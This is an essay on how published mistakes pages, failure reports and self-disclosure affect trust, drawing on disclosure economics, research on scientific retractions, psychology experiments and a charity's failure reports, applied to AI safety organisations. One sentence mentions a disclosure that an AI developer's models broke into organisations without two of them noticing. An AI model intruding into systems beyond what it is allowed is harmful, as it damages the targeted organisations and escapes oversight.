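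A mistakes page can help readers tell a careful organisation from a careless one if publishing it hurts the careless one more. Suppose that being trusted is worth 10 to each organisation, and that the embarrassment of each published error subtracts 1. The careful organisation has made 5 mistakes and the careless one 20. If they have to list every mistake, the careful organisation gains 10 − 5 = 5 by publishing and the careless one loses 10, so only the careful one publishes. But if they can choose what to list, the careless organisation can also publish five mistakes and gain 5, and readers see two similar pages.

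Existing mistakes pages are closer to earning trust than to informing readers. CEA and Giving What We Can both say their lists are incomplete, and GiveWell excludes missteps that mainly hurt its own productivity or growth. A careless organisation may find its page easier to produce, because it spends less time looking for errors.

An organisation that expects critics to check its mistakes page takes a risk when it leaves out a serious error, and the risk grows with the number of errors it hides. After an anonymous reviewer circulated drafts criticising CEA, for example, CEA added several problems that had been missing from its page. A mistakes page gives readers much less reason to trust the organisation if nobody checks it.

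### When silence counts as bad news

Publishing can also inform readers when it costs everyone the same, as long as readers can verify what is published. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, notes that many studies assume private information is not credible without a costly signal. He instead assumes, as most theories of disclosure do, that managers can make verifiable announcements.

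Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out the basic argument in 1981. Suppose every organisation has reviewed itself and has a verified quality score. The scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each organisation can publish its score or say nothing. If nobody publishes, readers assume that each organisation is average, at 50, so those above 50 publish. Readers then know that the silent organisations are between 0 and 50, and assume 25. Those between 25 and 50 then publish, which lowers the assumption to 12.5, and so on until nearly everyone has published. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* goes through the same steps with students' grades and proves that no other outcome is stable.

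In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one model's low lifetime cost. A sensible customer wonders why the salesman chose that chart.

The argument weakens if publishing takes a lot of work. Suppose that work is as bad for an organisation as losing c points of reputation, and that organisations below some cutoff T stay silent. An organisation at the cutoff gets T − c by publishing and T/2, the average of everyone below the cutoff, by staying silent. These are equal when T = 2c. If c is 10, organisations below 20 stay silent, and readers correctly rate silent organisations at 10, their average. Staff time is the reason CEA and AI safety funders most readily give for publishing few evaluations, so the work involved may explain some of the silence.

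Readers also have to be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a game where one player could disclose private information to another. Players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers seldom find out what a silent AI safety organisation withheld, so they are probably too trusting as well.

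### Organisations that have never looked

The argument also assumes that every organisation has information to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release wouldn't hurt their firm's earnings. In his model, as Smith explains it, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

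Let p be the share of organisations that have never reviewed themselves. Their average quality is 50, and they are all silent. Organisations that have reviewed themselves stay silent if they score below a cutoff T. At the cutoff, an organisation does equally well either way, so T must equal the average quality of all the silent organisations:

T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] / [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)]

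If half have never reviewed themselves, this simplifies to T + T²/200 = 50, which gives T = 100 × (√2 − 1), or about 41.

Of 100 organisations, 29 publish, 50 have nothing to publish, and about 21 stay silent because they scored below 41. Those low scorers average about 21, but the average quality of all 71 silent organisations is 41, so an organisation that scored 40 does slightly better by saying nothing.

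For other values of p, the solution is T = 100√p / (1 + √p):

| Share that never reviewed themselves | Reviewed organisations stay silent below | Share of all organisations that publish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |

Where reviews are optional, weak organisations can hide bad results without lying, and even rational readers can misjudge them. In the 50% case, readers overrate the 21 organisations with bad results by about 20 points on average, and underrate the 50 that never did a review by about 9.

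An organisation does best for its reputation by reviewing itself in private and publishing only if the result is good. In the same example, its expected reputation is then about 59, compared with 41 if it never reviews itself. Promising beforehand to publish removes that option. GiveWell says it expects to publish a page on every grant it recommends, so readers can count any missing pages. If a funder required all its grantees to review themselves, those that published nothing could no longer claim that they hadn't done a review, even if the funder let them decide whether to publish.

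Readers sometimes already know that an organisation has looked for its mistakes. 80,000 Hours says it still learns from its mistakes internally, so ignorance of them can't explain why it stopped updating its public page. Smith likewise argues that when company managers clearly have the information, the cost of disclosing it is a more likely explanation for their silence than ignorance.

On strategic judgment, almost every organisation is in the same position as those that never looked. Smith notes that the model also fits managers who have information but can't credibly convey it. An AI safety group may sincerely believe that its strategy lowered the risk of catastrophe, but it has no verified score to publish. The top row of the table therefore applies, and readers should infer very little from silence.

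Readers should also be careful about comparing fields. Smith shows that if quality follows a bell curve and everyone knows the average, a higher average doesn't make disclosure more likely. Effective altruism groups seem to keep more mistakes pages than AI safety groups, but that alone isn't evidence that they are better run.

These theories don't easily explain mistakes pages, which organisations use to publish bad news. Smith acknowledges that company managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain, and suggests that they may fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming. A list of small errors can also be good news if readers take it to mean that the organisation looked hard and found nothing worse.

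### Scientists who report their own errors

The best large-scale evidence on whether people benefit from a reputation for honesty comes from science. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) studied how citations to a scientist's earlier work change after a journal retracts one of their papers. It covered 667 retracted papers by scientists with no other retractions, and about 45,000 of those scientists' earlier papers. It compared each earlier paper with two others from the same field and year that had been cited at nearly the same rate before the retraction.

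| Change in yearly citations | Authors reported the error | Authors did not report it |
|---|---|---|
| The retracted paper, after five or more years | −86% | −82% |
| Each earlier paper, in the first two years | No significant change | −4.7% |
| Each earlier paper, after five or more years | No significant change | −12.5% |

Earlier papers in the right-hand column lost an average of 6.9% a year. Each author had about 26 earlier papers, so each author's total loss was 2.4 citations a year, nearly as many as the 2.9 that the average retracted paper lost.

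Scientists seem to have reacted quite sensibly. They largely stopped citing the faulty paper regardless of who reported the error, but they kept citing the author's other work if the author had reported it.

However, Lu and colleagues point out that self-reported errors may more often be honest mistakes. A researcher who finds a contaminated sample has less reason to hide the problem than one who invented the data. Authors reported the error themselves in only 22% of the 1,423 retractions in the database. The difference in citations could reflect the seriousness of the errors, the authors' honesty, or both.

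The finding applies best to organisations that publish measurements. METR's correction of its time horizons is a close parallel, because METR itself reported a specific error in a published calculation. The finding therefore gives some reason to expect that METR's other work kept its reputation. It applies much less to strategists, because strategic advice has no equivalent of a journal retraction. An organisation that admits its advice was "too focused" on something has not withdrawn any particular claim, so readers don't know what to stop relying on.

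### Experiments on confessing first

Psychologists use the term "stealing thunder" for when people reveal their own wrongdoing before someone else does. They can separate the effect of the confession from the seriousness of the error by making up both.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,573 students in Canada and Spain. The students read about a fictional politician whose team had accepted a prohibited donation, or a fictional doctor who had neglected a patient. Some read that a third party had revealed the misconduct, and others that the man had confessed.

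The main experiment, with 201 students, used a nine-point scale:

| Who revealed the donation | Average trustworthiness |
|---|---|
| An oversight committee | 3.8 |
| The politician | 4.8 |
| The politician, who also explained why he was confessing | 5.6 |
| The politician, who also explained how his team had found the problem | 5.7 |

Across all six experiments, confessing increased trust slightly, with a correlation of 0.13. The explanations increased trust further, though they added no important facts about the offence. Whether the man had done anything to put things right made no detectable difference.

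Some of the extra trust may be justified, since a person who confesses is probably more honest than one who waits for a committee to expose him. But the students also rated the man who confessed as slightly more expert, and confessing to a prohibited donation is no evidence of expertise. Similarly, readers of a mistakes page should not take an organization's honesty about its errors as evidence that it knows what to do about AI.

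CEA and Giving What We Can both begin their mistakes pages by explaining why they publish them. Readers can reasonably want that explanation, but the experiments suggest that it may earn trust even from people who don't read the mistakes themselves.

How much trust an admission earns depends on whether readers see it as a persuasion tactic. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that mock jurors treated damaging evidence as less serious when the side it hurt brought it up first, but this advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) similarly found that companies gained from revealing a crisis first when readers were not explicitly aware of the intent to persuade. Many people who read AI safety organisations' work often discuss signalling, so they may be harder to win over than jurors.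 They could also wrongly dismiss an honest admission as public relations.

Prior reputation matters too. In *Softening the blow* (2013), disclosing bad news first helped companies with a poor reputation but made no difference for well-regarded ones. If this holds for AI, a laboratory that many people distrust has more to gain from reporting its own incidents than a respected research group. In *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure*, disclosing first improved 180 Dutch participants' trust in companies and willingness to buy from them, though the type of crisis also mattered.

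These studies compare confessing with being exposed by someone else, so they don't show that confessing is better than keeping quiet and never being exposed. However, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave more credit for a confession when outsiders were unlikely to discover the offence. Anthropic's disclosure fits that description because two of the three organisations its models had broken into had not noticed.

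The larger limitation is that the participants judged strangers after a few minutes of reading, and the researchers measured how much they trusted someone, not whether that trust was accurate. A funder who has worked with an AI safety group for years has far more evidence to judge it by. A better test would show an organisation's mistakes page to half of a group of readers and ask everyone to predict how the organisation will do on specific tasks over the next year. If the readers who saw the page were more optimistic but no more accurate, the page would have earned their trust without informing them.

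### The failure reports of Engineers Without Borders Canada

Engineers Without Borders Canada, a development charity that works mainly in Africa, has more experience publicising its failures than most AI safety organisations. A few volunteers wrote the first failure report and handed it out at the annual meeting in January 2009, where the chief executive first learned of it. The report became a yearly publication.

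In the foreword to the charity EWB Canada's *2012 Failure Report* (2012), Ashley Good writes that the report attracts staff who appreciate the difficulty of the work and funders who welcome innovation. But she says that as a learning tool, it "is most certainly its own failure". Similar problems came up year after year, and publishing a story didn't mean that anyone would act on it. One of that year's contributors wrote about failing to learn from the failure report.

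This is what we would expect if admitting mistakes mainly earns trust, though it is the charity's own verdict and not an independent study. How EWB Canada chose stories may have contributed. It looked for stories that shed light on wider problems and for ones that showed the "strength and resilience" of the people telling them, so a story of plain incompetence with no lesson would fit poorly.

Some entries are still very informative. A student group in British Columbia lost a sponsor worth $6,000 a year because nobody contacted the company when a five-year agreement ended. The writer had assumed that such a large company wouldn't notice, but it did, and it concluded that the students were too disorganised to get in touch. The students spent five months on a new proposal, which the company turned down. A reader learns what went wrong and what it cost, but little about whether the charity's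 approach to poverty works. Over half of the 2012 report is about internal operations. In EWB Canada's *2017 Failure Report* (2018), five of the eight stories are in the section on local chapters.

Publication sometimes led to change. *Fail Forward*, an account of the reports written from inside the charity, describes a team leader in Uganda who admitted to seeking influence before he understood local conditions. He says that publishing this led his team to send new staff to do fieldwork first. In another case, a manager had already applied the lessons of a failed campaign before the story appeared, so publication didn't cause that change.

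Other charities showed less interest in taking part. In 2011 Good started a website where any organisation could describe its failures, but it received fewer than 30 stories in two years despite plenty of press coverage. Bunting (2011) admired the charity for "breaking all the rules" with its report. The website that republished her article was cooler about the idea, introducing it as potentially a clever way to attract donors.

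AI safety organisations resemble this charity in that the people paying for the work are not the people it is meant to help. *Fail Forward* notes that development has no market to punish failure and that donors tend to stop funding projects that fail. But a development charity can eventually check whether a well still works. If a failure report taught this charity so little even though it could make such checks, an AI safety group should not expect to learn much from its own mistakes page unless someone has the job of acting on the entries.

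### Who has used these records to make a decision?

The charity also provides the most direct evidence that a record of failures changed someone's decision. Michael Kennedy, who joined its water and sanitation team, told Good, "The failure report is the reason I am in Malawi right now." He had no previous experience with the charity and took the report as a sign that it would listen if he disagreed with its approach, and he says it did.

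*Fail Forward* also claims that at least 90% of staff and volunteers say the report was important in their decision to get involved. It doesn't explain where this figure comes from, and the charity had about 45,000 members at the time, so a complete survey seems unlikely. The figure also excludes people who read the report and decided not to join. Still, Kennedy's reasoning was sound. He used the report to judge whether he could raise objections at work, which a failure report can plausibly show.

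In and around AI safety, the clearest effects of these records were on people already involved in the work. GiveWell's red teaming changed its own grants. FutureSearch and Scott Alexander, who drew on records connected with *AI 2027*, had both contributed to the project. In none of these cases did an outside funder, employer or strategist say that a mistakes page or a prediction record had changed whom they funded, hired or listened to.

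Some funders may well have turned down applicants because of a mistakes page, but they make most of these decisions in private and would have little reason to announce them. Funders may also not need the page, because they can ask the organisation directly. Public records should matter more to people without that access, such as small donors, job applicants and officials looking for advice.

Grantmakers could easily find out how much these records matter to them. A funder could record in each grant write-up whether any published review, mistakes page or forecasting score had affected the recommendation, and in which direction, and report the totals after a year. If they nearly always made the applicant look better, the funder would have good reason to suspect that it was rewarding candour and learning little else.
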